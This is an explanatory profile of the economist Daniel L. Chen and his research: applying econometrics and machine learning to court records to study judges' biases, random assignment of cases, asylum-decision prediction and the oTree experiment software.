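# Daniel L. Chen: economist and legal scholar at the Toulouse School of Economics

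## Who is Daniel L. Chen, and where has he studied and worked?

Daniel L. Chen is an economist and lawyer who studies how judges and other officials make decisions. He holds a research post with the CNRS, France's national research centre, and is on the research faculty of the Toulouse School of Economics. In AI and law, he is known mostly for applying machine learning (software that learns to make predictions from past examples) to court records to look for rulings that depend on something other than the case. In October 2024 he gave a talk at Harvard, which the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences announced as *Can AI Help Courts Be Fair and Just?* (2024), and he is writing a book on the subject, *Machine Justice*.

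Chen's field is law and economics, which uses the theories and statistical methods of economics to study legal rules and decisions. An economist in this field might study whether the death penalty deters crime, using a model of people's incentives and data on their behavior. On his website, *Daniel L. Chen*, Chen describes a division in the field between the consequentialist view, that the best law is the one with the greatest benefits net of costs, and the deontological view, that law follows from duties regardless of costs and benefits. He asks whether people act on duty and how an economist could model it if they do. He calls what people regard as the moral and right thing to do "normative commitments", and much of his work on courts began as a way to measure them.

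### Education

Chen earned a BA and an MS in applied mathematics and economics at Harvard, where Michael Kremer advised his thesis, then a PhD in economics at MIT under Esther Duflo and a JD at Harvard Law School. The advisers' names come from a biography by EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy policy institute. The Toulouse School of Economics page *Daniel L. Chen* dates the PhD to 2004 and the JD to 2009. Neither source dates the BA or MS, but Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Radcliffe Institute Announces 2024-2025 Fellows* puts him in the college class of 1999.

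Only IAST's *Rapport d'activité 2015* (2015), the annual report of the Toulouse institute Chen joined that year, describes his doctoral thesis at MIT as one in law. This is almost certainly a mistake, because MIT has no law school and RePEc's *Daniel Li Chen*, an entry in a register of economists, lists the degree under MIT's economics department.

Chen's two advisers, Kremer and Duflo, shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics with Abhijit Banerjee for bringing experiments to the study of poverty. Their main tool, which Chen later used in his own work, was the randomized controlled trial, an experiment that assigns a treatment by chance and compares those who received it with those who did not. For example, a government may want to know whether a training course changes how its officials decide. If officials sign up for themselves, the keen ones will take the course, and a later comparison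 will partly measure keenness. If a lottery picks who goes, the two groups will be alike on average in age, ability, opinions and everything else, recorded or not. A later difference between them then comes from the course or from chance, and statistics can estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference that large. Chen says he has run such trials, many of them on justice systems, in 17 countries. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy also lists him, on its page *Daniel L. Chen*, as lead investigator of DE JURE, a World Bank research programme on courts.

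Early in his career, Chen studied religion as well as judges. His 2010 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* was about the Islamic revival in Indonesia during the country's financial crisis, a topic closer to Duflo's field of development economics than to law.

### Duke, Zurich and Toulouse

Chen was a tenure-track assistant professor at Duke University, with his primary appointment in law and others in economics and public policy. He also held the chair of law and economics at ETH Zurich, the Swiss federal institute of technology, and co-founded a centre for the subject there. EPIC describes both posts but gives no years, and Chen's website and Toulouse profile mention neither post.

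Chen probably worked at Duke at some point between 2009 and 2014. The job was mainly in law, so it probably began after his law degree of 2009, and it probably came before ETH, since he moved to Toulouse from Zurich. He was at ETH by the autumn of 2014. GSI's *NORMCOMMIT* (2014), a record in a German laboratory's database of European grants, lists ETH as coordinator of a grant of his that started on 1 September that year. He was still in Zurich in March 2015, when Chen, Schonger and Wickens's working paper *oTree* (2015) gave ETH as the address of all its authors. The journal version, published in January 2016, gave his addresses as Toulouse and a programme on labour at Harvard Law School.

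Chen moved to Toulouse in 2015, when IAST took him on as a visitor from ETH for one year. It introduced him as a newcomer in the spring and summer issue of its magazine. The Toulouse School of Economics lists him in 2017 and 2018 as a professor at Université Toulouse Capitole, the city's university for law, economics and management, and from 2018 as a CNRS researcher. His formal position between the visit and the professorship is unclear, but the university's publication list has dozens of his working papers from 2016, so he was clearly active in Toulouse.

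IAST also says he spent time at Oxford, UCLA and Chicago, but gives no dates or job titles. The library catalogue EconBiz lists Texas Christian University as another affiliation under *Daniel L. Chen*. His biographies do not mention it, and it may be the affiliation of someone else with the same name.

Chen belongs to both the Toulouse School of Economics and the Institute for Advanced Study in Toulouse (IAST). The Toulouse School of Economics is the economics school of Université Toulouse Capitole, and its researchers include university professors and scientists employed by national bodies such as the CNRS. IAST is smaller and opened in 2011. According to its *Activity Report 2016* (2016), it brings together nine disciplines, from anthropology and biology to law and sociology, to study human behaviour. IAST operates under the same foundation as the economics school and describes itself as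 a "sister institution", but it recruits and runs its research separately.

Chen is a *directeur de recherche* at the CNRS, the higher of the two main grades for its permanent scientists. Research directors are civil servants who do research full time, lead projects and supervise younger researchers, with no duty to teach. The Toulouse School of Economics translates the title as "senior researcher". This is more accurate than "the Director of Research", used by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which wrongly suggests that he is in charge of all research at the CNRS.

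It is less clear whether he currently does that job. In July 2026 the Toulouse School of Economics listed him as on leave from the CNRS. IAST's French page, *Daniel L. Chen*, lists him as *en disponibilité*, the French civil service's term for unpaid leave from which an official can ask to return. Neither gives a starting date or a reason. The Berkman Klein Center and Stanford's behavioural sciences centre, where he is a fellow this year, list his CNRS and Toulouse posts as current and do not mention leave. They also call him a professor at the Toulouse School of Economics, but the school says his professorship ended in 2018. They are probably using "professor" loosely, for American readers, to mean a researcher on the school's faculty.

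### Fellowships and the Moral AI chair

The leave is consistent with a series of American fellowships, although no official page connects the two. From July 2023 to August 2024 he was at the American Bar Foundation, a research institute on law, for a project with Eric Reinhart on racial disparities and U.S. judges. He spent 2024–25 at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute as the Evelyn Green Davis Fellow, working on using AI to find inefficiency and bias in judicial systems. For 2025–26 he was a national fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy research institute at Stanford.

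Chen's current fellowship is at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS), where his project is the book, according to the CASBS profile *Daniel Chen*. The profile doesn't give a year for the fellowship, but Chen lists it as 2026–27, which is consistent with the profile's description of Hoover as a past post. CASBS (2026) announced that the 2026–27 fellows would arrive in early September 2026.

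In Toulouse he is also a co-chair of Moral AI, a research team with its own programme at ANITI, the city's institute for artificial intelligence. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon holds the chair, and the economist Ingela Alger is the other co-chair. The team studies moral decisions that involve people and machines, such as how people want self-driving cars to spread risk among road users. The project closest to Chen's own work uses machine learning to detect judges' implicit attitudes.

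The Berkman Klein Center presents Chen as lead investigator of AMICUS, a team of computer scientists, economists and lawyers who aim to measure how well justice systems work. Chen describes AMICUS as a €14 million proposal to the European Research Council that was "recommended for funding in 2024". That does not mean the grant was awarded, and the roughly €12.9 million he reports in awarded grants is too small to include it.

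### oTree

Many researchers who have never read Chen's work on courts have used his software, oTree, a free program for running economic experiments. Chen and his co-creators, Martin Schonger and Chris Wickens, wrote about it while all three were in Zurich. In these experiments, volunteers play a game for real money and researchers record their choices. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. Refusals are interesting because a player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

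Before oTree, most laboratories used z-Tree, a program by the economist Urs Fischbacher that ran on Windows desktop computers. This limited experiments to university computer rooms, and mostly to student participants. Chen, Schonger and Wickens (2016) designed *oTree* to let researchers run the same games anywhere with a web browser.

The researcher writes the rules, screens and payments in the programming language Python, or adapts a game from the oTree library. The program runs on a server, which can be a rented machine or a laptop, and produces a separate link for each participant to open on a phone, tablet or computer, with nothing to install. The researcher can follow every choice in a live table. Before the real session, the researcher can run hundreds of artificial players through the game in a few seconds to catch errors, such as a rule that leaves someone owing money. At the end,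 the program lists what each participant has earned.

Because the code stays the same, a researcher can try an experiment cheaply online and then repeat it in a laboratory, or link players in different cities. Chen and colleagues suggest taking a suitcase of 40 tablets to a train station or a high school and recruiting hundreds of people in a day. Online, the software can pay workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small tasks.

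At publication, more than a thousand people had taken part in oTree experiments at laboratories in Zurich, Magdeburg and Hamburg. By Chen's own count, the software has now been used in more than 23 countries and 10 academic disciplines, and has over 742 code repositories on GitHub, the code-sharing site, though not every repository may have led to a finished study. Separately, Economics Games announced in *oTree Games* that it had built the software into its site of classroom games.

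### The European grant and the lottery of judges

Chen developed oTree partly under the grant that had begun in Zurich, a European Research Council Consolidator Grant for mid-career scientists. Toulouse later hosted the grant, which ran until 31 August 2019 and was worth $2.2 million according to the Toulouse School of Economics. Titled "Origins and Effects of Normative Commitments", it funded research on whether people obey the law because of the penalties or because they think the law is legitimate.

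CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, describes a plan with two parts. In health care, Chen would test whether payments from drug companies change what doctors prescribe, and whether laws requiring disclosure of those payments make any difference. He had U.S. data on more than two billion prescription claims a year for this work. In courts, he would study the effects of rulings in 24 areas of law, including free speech, capital punishment and sexual harassment. The final report, CORDIS's *Origins and Effects of Normative Commitments*, begins with oTree and 12 terabytes of data on American judges and courts. That summary does not mention health care, though Chen and three co-authors published an article on payments to physicians in 2019.

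The court half of the plan relies on random assignment, in which courts allocate cases to judges by chance. Many courts already do this for reasons such as fairness or an even workload. Suppose two judges each draw 500 asylum cases from the same pool, and one grants 60% of them while the other grants 20%. If the draw was random, both judges had much the same mix of applicants, so a gap that large must come from the judges. This is close to a randomized trial, and researchers can analyze the results afterwards. The comparison fails if a clerk steers the hard cases to a specialist, so a careful study first checks that the cases before each judge look alike.

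In an earlier project, Chen studied death sentences in the British Army during the First World War. The army carried out some and commuted others in a pattern he treats as random, which let him estimate whether executions deterred other soldiers or made them see the army's authority as less legitimate.

In common law countries, an appeal court's ruling binds later courts, so the random assignment of judges to a case can change the law. Researchers can study how society changes afterwards. To isolate these chance changes in the law, Chen planned to predict rulings from the personal characteristics of the assigned judges, using a statistical method that he and three co-authors had published in *Econometrica* in 2012.

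## How did his research on judges lead to machine learning?

Chen came to machine learning through the problem of measuring how court rulings affect the economy. Judges often argue about these effects without data. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a city to take private land and transfer it to another private owner for economic development. In *Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law* (2018), Chen points out that the justices could only speculate about whether such takings spur growth or widen inequality.

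Chen gives three reasons why it is misleading to measure the effects of rulings by comparing places where courts protected property owners with places where they sided with the government. First, rulings follow social and economic trends, so a property boom might affect both house prices and court decisions. Second, courts change several areas of law at around the same time, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered. Third, a ruling alters which disputes reach court. Once precedent favors owners, people with weaker claims start to sue, so owners may win no more often than before even though the law has changed considerably.

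### Judges as instruments

Federal appeals in the United States offer a way around this. Most of the appeals courts, called circuits, cover several states each. Three judges, drawn at random from a pool of 8 to 40, decide each appeal. Their ruling binds the lower courts in that circuit, and about 98% of rulings are final. Judges also differ in predictable ways. In cases on the separation of church and state, for example, panels with more Jewish judges more often vote for separation. So in some years, by chance, a circuit's property cases go to judges who tend to favor owners.

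That luck is an instrumental variable: a source of variation that changes a cause (here, the rulings) and affects the outcome only through that cause. The estimate uses two equations. The first, called the first stage, predicts the rulings from the judges' traits:

$$\text{Law}_{ct} = \pi_1 Z_{1,ct} + \dots + \pi_p Z_{p,ct} + \text{controls} + v_{ct}$$

The second relates the outcome to the rulings:

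$$Y_{ct} = \beta\,\text{Law}_{ct} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $c$ is the circuit and $t$ the year. $\text{Law}$ is the number of rulings for owners, each $Z$ is a trait of the judges on the panels, and $Y$ is an outcome such as house prices. The coefficient $\beta$ is the effect of one more ruling for owners on $Y$. Simply comparing places can misestimate $\beta$ because $\varepsilon$, everything else that affects $Y$, may be related to the rulings. The draw of judges is unrelated to local booms, so the researcher estimates $\beta$ using only the part of the rulings that the judges' traits predict.

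The controls have to include the make-up of the whole pool of judges, because presidents appoint judges and the share of Democratic appointees in a circuit changes with politics. Only the difference between the panels and the pool is random. The method also assumes that judges' traits matter only through the rulings the researcher counts. This could fail if a judge who favors owners also writes a broader opinion, which could affect prices even if owners won the same number of cases.

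### Too many traits

Researchers have far too many traits to choose from. Records show each judge's gender, race, religion, education, earlier service on a lower court and the party of the appointing president. A researcher can count, square or combine these across a panel, and random assignment makes all of the results valid instruments. For their work on property cases, Chen and his co-author Yeh first picked two instruments by intuition: whether a panel included a judge who reported no religion, and whether it included one with a law degree from a public university.

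Using every trait instead would bias the estimate. With as many instruments as observations, the first stage can reproduce each year's rulings exactly, including any part that came from a local boom. The "predicted" rulings are then the same as the actual rulings, so the researcher is again making the misleading comparison of places. Using fewer instruments reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

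Chen's *Econometrica* article of 2012, which first circulated as Belloni, Chen and colleagues (2010), *Sparse Models and Methods for Optimal Instruments*, solved this by letting the data choose. The method is LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes large coefficients and sets many of them to zero. It picks the first-stage coefficients that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(d_i - z_i'\pi\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j\,|\pi_j|$$

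where $d_i$ is the number of rulings for owners in observation $i$ and $z_i$ is the list of traits. The first term is the average squared error of the prediction, as in ordinary regression. The second is a charge on the size of each coefficient. The weights $w_j$ adjust for how noisy each trait is, and $\lambda$ sets the price. A trait that barely improves the prediction isn't worth its charge, so its coefficient is exactly zero. Belloni and colleagues also gave a rule for setting $\lambda$, which raises the price as the list of candidates grows, because a longer list contains more traits that look useful by chance.

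LASSO drops some traits and shrinks the coefficients on the rest. To undo most of the shrinkage, the researcher runs an ordinary regression on the selected traits alone, a step called Post-LASSO. The predictions from that regression serve as the instrument.

In an example with invented numbers, panels can have three traits. Each trait is present in half of the observations, is unrelated to the others, and is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent. An ordinary regression gives coefficients of 0.50 for a public law degree, 0.08 for past work as a prosecutor and −0.05 for an in-state college. In this example, $\lambda/n$ is 0.2 and the weights are 1.

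- **Public law degree:** Keeping the full 0.50 costs 0.10 in penalty. Dropping the trait adds 0.25 to the squared error. The cheapest choice is a coefficient of 0.40, which adds 0.01 in error and 0.08 in penalty.
- **Prosecutor:** Keeping 0.08 costs 0.016, while dropping it adds only 0.0064 in error, so LASSO drops it.
- **In-state college:** LASSO drops this for the same reason.

Post-LASSO then restores the law-degree coefficient to 0.50, so observations with the trait have one more ruling for owners than those without it. If house prices are 2% higher where the trait is present, the estimated effect is 2% per ruling.

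The method assumes sparsity, meaning that a small number of instruments, which the researcher need not identify in advance, predicts the rulings almost as well as the full list. If $s$ instruments are enough, the error from leaving out the rest must be no larger than about $\sqrt{s/n}$, where $n$ is the sample size. This is roughly the sampling error that would remain if the researcher knew the right $s$ instruments from the start. LASSO doesn't have to select exactly the right traits, because small mistakes in selection make no difference to the estimate in large samples.

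Belloni and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a true effect of 1 and 100 observations. In one version, five of the 100 candidate instruments mattered. The standard estimate, which used nearly all the instruments, was typically 0.35 too high, and a test that should reject the true value 5% of the time did so 96% of the time. With LASSO, the typical error fell to 0.035 and the rejection rate to 5%. But when 50 instruments each mattered a little, LASSO selected none in 498 of 500 runs. The method works poorly if judges' votes depend slightly on many things rather than strongly on a few.

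### Eminent domain

Belloni and colleagues then applied the method to eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. They studied how one more appeal ruling in favor of an owner affected three house price indexes and state GDP. The table gives the estimates in percent, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Observations | Candidate instruments | Selected | Effect with LASSO | Effect with the two hand-picked traits |
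|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, metropolitan | 312 | 138 | 1 | 3.7 (4.7) | 2.6 (4.4) |
| House prices, non-metropolitan | 110 | 143 | 4 | 3.6 (1.3) | 4.8 (2.1) |
| House prices, 20 large metropolitan areas | 183 | 147 | 2 | 6.3 (2.5) | 6.0 (3.0) |
| State GDP | 312 | 138 | 1 | 1.3 (1.6) | 1.7 (1.6) |

Two of the four effects, both on house prices, are clearly above zero. LASSO's gain in precision over Chen and Yeh's hand-picked traits is useful but modest, and for metropolitan prices its standard error is slightly larger. With all 138 instruments, an estimator designed for long lists gave a standard error of 312% for metropolitan prices, 67 times the LASSO figure. LASSO selected the public law degree for every outcome, so Chen and Yeh's intuition was partly right.

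The house-price estimates need some caution. Six percent is a lot for one ruling to add to prices across a region, and the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 11%. The non-metropolitan result also fits poorly with the theory, which requires $s^2\log^2(p)/n$ to be close to zero (with $n$ in place of $p$ if $n$ is larger). If $s$ is the number of instruments selected, this quantity is about 0.1 for metropolitan prices but 3.6 for non-metropolitan ones, which is not close to zero, although there is no official cut-off.

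The effect on growth is even less certain. In his 2018 article, Chen cites later work with Yeh, which found that government power to take property increases both growth and inequality. The GDP estimate in the table points in the opposite direction, but it was too imprecise to be conclusive.

### Beyond LASSO

LASSO can choose only from terms the researcher has written down. In *Mostly Harmless Machine Learning*, Chen, Chen and Lewis (2020) showed how to use more flexible methods in the first stage, such as random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. They train the model on one half of the sample and use it to predict the other half, so that memorizing the data doesn't improve its predictions. They also let the control variables enter only linearly. Otherwise the model might predict rulings from, say, the square of a control, and the estimate would no longer come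 from the random assignment of judges.

Chen and colleagues tried using machine learning in the first stage of an instrumental variables analysis, to estimate whether appeal court reversals of trial court decisions lead to shorter criminal sentences. The usual first stage was very weak, with an F-statistic of 1.5, when economists normally want at least 10. The machine learning estimates were more precise and suggested that sentences fell by one to two months, but they were also consistent with no effect. Angrist and Frandsen had argued in 2019 that machine learning adds little to instrumental variables in practice. Chen and colleagues replied that this depends on the data, and that researchers can check by testing whether the flexible model predicts unseen data better than a simple regression does. In the schooling data that Angrist and Frandsen had used, the simple regression did at least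 as well.

### The gambler's fallacy

A first stage predicts rulings from factors unrelated to the merits of the case. That predictability is useful to an economist who studies house prices, but it is a problem for the person in front of the judge. Chen's next well-known study was about that problem.

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that chance evens out quickly, so that after three heads a coin is "due" to land tails. People expect short sequences to look balanced. In slides for a talk on the study, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) compared an imagined series of 21 coin flips, with no run longer than two, with a real one that had five heads in a row and later five tails. A judge who makes the same mistake might grant asylum twice, feel that a third grant would be too many, and look harder for reasons to refuse.

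In *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) tested whether the previous decision of an asylum judge, loan officer or baseball umpire predicted the next one in a way that the merits could not explain. For asylum courts, they compared each judge's decisions just after a grant with those just after a refusal, adjusting for the applicant's characteristics and for how many people the judge and the city's other judges had recently accepted.

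In a sample of about 106,000 asylum decisions, judges were 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points less likely, depending on the controls, to grant asylum if they had granted the previous application. Judges grant about 35% of applications overall, so about 37,000 people in the sample came just after a grant. Roughly 400 to 600 of them would have received asylum had they come after a refusal instead. Refusal usually leads to deportation, so even a small difference is serious.

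Loan officers were also less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one, and umpires were less likely to call a strike after calling one. A PBS summary described the bias as slight. Umpires are a useful check because cameras record where each pitch crossed the plate, so researchers can tell when a call was wrong.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue's working paper *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* reports that the effect was stronger among moderate and inexperienced decision-makers, after longer streaks, and when people had less incentive to be accurate. The gambler's fallacy explains this pattern better than quotas do, since a quota should constrain experienced judges too. The three could not fully rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary case looks weak because the one before it was strong. Either way, an applicant's outcome depends on the cases that came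 before.

The position of a case in the queue is an extraneous factor, one that should not affect a ruling but does. After this study, Chen looked for many more such factors, and he later trained models to predict asylum decisions partly to find them. He also saw an awkward link to his earlier work. Any extraneous factor that sways rulings by chance is an error worth removing from the courts, but researchers can also use it as an instrument to measure the effects of rulings.

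### Economics lessons for judges

An asylum decision is a yes or a no, but appeal judges also explain their rulings in written opinions, which give researchers a record of their reasoning. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) used these opinions to study whether an economics course changed how federal judges think and rule.

The course was the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a two-week program that the legal scholar Henry Manne started in 1976. Business and conservative foundations helped pay for it, and judges stayed at a beachside hotel for free. Lecturers included Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who praised the teaching.

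To measure economic language, Ash and colleagues began with a list of eleven terms typical of law and economics, such as "externality" and "transaction costs". Counting these terms didn't work because most opinions contain none, so they used word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "economics" is closer to "markets" than to "constitution". An opinion's score is how close its words are to the economic terms, so an opinion that weighs costs against benefits can score high without using any term on the list.

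A high score might only mean that the judge had a business case. Random assignment guards against this. Ash and colleagues also checked that judges did not sit on more economics cases after the course. A second measure of economic language, which correlated only weakly with the first, gave similar results.

The design compares each judge before and after the course with colleagues who attended in other years:

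$$Y_{ijct} = \alpha_j + \alpha_{ct} + \gamma\,\text{After}_{jt} + \text{controls} + \epsilon_{ijct}$$

$\alpha_j$ removes each judge's fixed habits, $\alpha_{ct}$ removes anything common to a court in a given year, and $\gamma$ is the change after attendance. The comparison excludes judges who never attended, because their rulings were already following a different trend. It can show only short-run effects, since the colleagues eventually take the course too.

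After the course, judges used more economic language and voted more often against agencies that regulate labor and the environment. The change in these votes was "sharp and sudden", according to a draft quoted by The Intercept (2018). Trial judges also became more likely to send defendants to prison, which was harder to predict because the course barely covered crime. Economists who write about deterrence favor heavy penalties when few offenders get caught, but they also count the cost of prisons and often prefer fines.

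The size of the sentencing effect is less clear because the study changed between versions. In a 2017 draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu reported that sentences were 20%, or about ten months, longer after a Supreme Court ruling gave judges more discretion. The accepted version relies mainly on whether a defendant went to prison at all. Their 2022 working paper, *Ideas Have Consequences*, also listed laxer antitrust enforcement among its main findings, but the abstract of the accepted version does not.

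The main reason to doubt that the course changed judges' rulings is that judges chose when to attend. A judge already warming to free-market ideas might have signed up for that reason, and later rulings would then reflect the earlier change of mind rather than the course. Ash and colleagues reply that judges could not easily time their attendance, because the course had more applicants than places and the organizers took judges in order of application. The appointing president's party did not predict the year a judge attended, and judges' rulings showed little sign of a shift before they went. The results also held after controlling for predictors of attendance selected by a method closely related to LASSO. Ash and colleagues accept that they cannot completely rule out selection.

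Their reply is stronger for the appeal courts than for sentencing. The course was oversubscribed from 1977 until the late 1980s, but the sentencing data start in 1992. Judges whose sentences appear both before and after the course must have attended in the 1990s, when there may have been no waiting list to make the timing of attendance random. The sentencing result therefore depends more on there being no trend in sentencing before judges attended.

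## What does he think AI should do in courts, and how good is the evidence?

Chen thinks courts should start by using AI to show judges where their decisions are inconsistent, and should test each step before giving AI a larger role. His case rests partly on two studies from 2017 that predicted the decisions of U.S. asylum judges. The predictions were more accurate than guessing, though by less than the headline figures suggest. They don't show on their own whether a judge decided badly.

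### Predicting asylum decisions

In *Can Machine Learning Help Predict the Outcome of Asylum Adjudications?*, Chen and Eagel (2017) used 492,903 decisions by 441 judges from 1981 to 2013. They gave their model 137 inputs about the case, the court, the judge, the weather, the news and recent trends in decisions. The case inputs included nationality and family size, and the news inputs tracked how often words connected with refugees appeared in the media. The model was a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. To predict each year's decisions, they trained it on all the cases from earlier years. By 2013 it predicted 82% of decisions correctly.

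Most applicants lose, so a program that always predicts denial also does quite well. Chen usually puts the grant rate at about 35%, which would make that program right 65% of the time. But only 25% of the decisions in Chen and Eagel's results were grants, so the program would have been right 75% of the time. Their model was right 78% of the time across all years. It was more useful than the three-point difference suggests, because it identified 76% of the grants and the simple program would have identified none. When the model predicted a grant, it was right 55% of the time.

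The 82% accuracy relied partly on information from after the date of the decision, although Chen and Eagel describe it as using only data available by then. One of the most important inputs was the judge's average grant rate, which left out the case in question but included the judge's later decisions. When Chen and Eagel removed inputs of this kind, accuracy averaged 79% over the period, so the later information probably made little difference overall.

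The other study, *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), by Dunn, Sagun and colleagues including Chen, tested how well a model can predict the outcome on the day a case opens, before the judge has heard anything. They trained random forests on 80% of 602,500 records and tested them on the rest. Asylum was granted in 35% of the records. The table compares the results with always predicting denial. The last column is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen grant above a randomly chosen denial, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

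| Inputs | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict denial) | 65% | 0.50 |
| Judge | 71% | 0.74 |
| Judge and opening date | 73% | 0.77 |
| Judge and nationality | 76% | 0.82 |
| Judge, nationality and opening date | 78% | 0.84 |
| All inputs | 82% | 0.88 |

Dunn and colleagues say in their abstract that the judge and the applicant's nationality are enough for 80% accuracy, but in their results those two inputs give 76%. They reached 80% only with all the inputs, including the hearing location and whether the applicant had a lawyer. They treat all of these as known when the case opens. Chen later described the 82% model as using everything known when the case closes, and gave 78% as the figure for the opening, which is probably the safest number to quote. However, the test records came from the same years as the training records. A model used for a real applicant could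 learn only from past cases, so its prediction might be slightly worse.

Dunn and colleagues hoped legal clinics would use such a model to estimate an applicant's chances and judges would use it to review their own habits. They also suggested a tool to show applicants which court gives them the best odds, since some could move to its area. This might help the people who move, but it would not change the differences between judges.

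### Predictability and indifference

Chen calls this kind of research judicial analytics, the use of data and prediction models to study how judges decide. In his 2018 article on the subject, he warns that "accuracy is not always a good thing". If the weather sways judges, the most accurate model of their decisions has to include the weather. A court that replaced its judges with that model would keep the bias, and the model would be slow to follow a landmark ruling that changed the law.

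Chen's main theoretical point is that judges can differ in two ways, which he writes as

$$Y = f_j(X) + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $Y$ is the decision, $X$ is the legally relevant facts, $f_j$ is how judge $j$ responds to those facts, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the prediction error. If $f_j$ differs between judges, the same applicant would have better odds with one than with another. Researchers had documented this in asylum courts for years. If the spread of $\varepsilon_j$ differs, some judges are harder to predict than others, and Chen thinks this can be unfair too.

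In *Machine Learning and the Rule of Law*, Chen offers judicial indifference as an explanation, suggesting that low predictive accuracy may identify cases in which the facts do not strongly incline a judge either way. A judge who is sure about a case will probably decide it the same way whatever happened that morning, but a small influence could sway a judge who has little preference between the outcomes. The gambler's fallacy would then matter most in these cases.

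Football results provide some evidence for this. In one of Chen's samples, which covered 22,282 asylum decisions, judges were 3.7 percentage points more likely to grant asylum the day after a National Football League win than after a loss. The effect almost disappeared when the applicant had a lawyer, perhaps because lawyers give judges firmer reasons to decide one way. But the difference in the effect between applicants with and without lawyers was 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so it could be due to chance.

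Chen sees a different problem when a judge's decisions are easy to predict as soon as a case opens. The judge may be making snap judgments, or may have decided before the hearing.

In an invented example, two judges in the same court each hear 100 asylum applicants, 40 from a country at war and 60 from a country at peace, and each judge grants 40 applications. Judge A grants asylum to everyone from the country at war and to nobody else. Judge B grants it to 16 of the 40 and 24 of the 60, or 40% of each group. A model given only nationality predicts Judge A's decisions perfectly. For Judge B, it can do no better than predict denial every time, which is right 60% of the time. Because the judges are equally lenient overall, comparing their grant rates would not reveal this difference.

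On Chen's reading, Judge A may be relying on a stereotype and Judge B may be indifferent, but both suspicions could be wrong. If the war endangers everyone from that country, Judge A is applying the law. Judge B may have granted asylum to exactly the 40 people who had medical evidence of torture, which the court's database does not record. If the data included that evidence, the model would predict Judge B's decisions perfectly too.

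Nationality is especially difficult for Chen's theory. He argues that the law should judge people on what they can control, and nobody chooses where they are born. Yet U.S. asylum law protects people who fear persecution because of their nationality, among other grounds, and the danger an applicant faces often depends on their home country. Chen accepts that country and date should sometimes settle a case, for example during a violent conflict. But he replies that judges would then be about equally predictable, and that in fact some are more predictable than others.

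Dunn and colleagues also anticipate the objection that applicants from one country might have very similar claims, which would make any judge look predictable. They reply that courts assign cases at random, so this should not make one judge more predictable than another. That is a good answer for judges in the same court, but a weaker one for comparisons across the country, because judges in New York, where the grant rate was 51%, did not hear cases from the same pool of applicants as judges in Florida, where it was 23%. Dunn and colleagues also accept that part of the pattern is arithmetic, because a judge who grants 5% of applications is at least 95% predictable, however carefully that judge reads each file.

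The best evidence offered for snap judgments is that highly predictable judges held fewer hearing sessions before deciding, although some judges may just get more simple cases. The finding fits badly with Chen's other idea, that low prediction accuracy is a sign of indifference, because the less predictable judges held more hearings, which would be odd if they didn't care about the facts.

The two ideas are compatible if a good judge is hard to predict when a case opens but easy to predict once all the evidence is in. To test that, researchers would need a good record of the evidence. Dunn and colleagues concede that the database may leave out relevant facts, and suggest that courts record more.

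Chen and Eagel had this problem themselves. They traced about 40% of their errors to Congolese applicants at what seems to be a New York court in the early 2000s, and suggested that the model had missed the effects of the Second Congo War. The figure looks doubtful, because if it means 40% of all their errors, it is about 43,000 cases, more than Dunn and colleagues counted for any nationality except Chinese. Still, they suggested a missing fact as the explanation and did not conclude that the judges were indifferent. The same explanation could apply to any judge whose decisions a model predicts badly.

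Chen has since used tests that depend less on accuracy. In his slides *Can AI Help Courts be Fair and Just?*, he reports that judges granted asylum more often and held more hearings after an appeal body unexpectedly reversed one of their decisions. He also looked at which refusals were upheld on appeal. If judges rank applicants sensibly, a lenient judge refuses only those with the weakest cases, so those refusals should rarely be overturned. Chen found this pattern among judges who respond to reversals, but not among less attentive ones. This is better evidence of inattention because a second body has reviewed each decision, although appeal bodies make mistakes too and not everyone appeals.

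### Newer evidence on predicting judges

Later research supports Chen's claim that the identity of the judge matters. In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) predicted 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separate. He trained some models on a single judge's past rulings and a general model on the rulings of many judges. The best single-judge models scored about 93 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, against 83 for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as much training data. The single-judge models did not work well on other judges. Local differences in the families who come to court could explain some of this, but French law gives judges a lot of freedom in these cases, so large personal differences are plausible.

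A study of Texas bail decisions comes closest to testing whether judges are indifferent when their decisions are unpredictable. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Eric Chen (not Daniel) and colleagues studied 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in the county that includes Houston. For each magistrate, they built every simple decision tree that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one, then looked for cases that all of the trees got wrong, which were about 18% of the total. They read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and in every one found either a mistake on the form or relevant information missing from the data, such as charges in another county or the severity of an assault.

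This makes it hard to infer indifference from low accuracy alone, but it doesn't rule indifference out, because a magistrate swayed by a bad mood would still write down a respectable reason. Manchanda and colleagues also found plenty of the kind of inconsistency Chen worries about. When they matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

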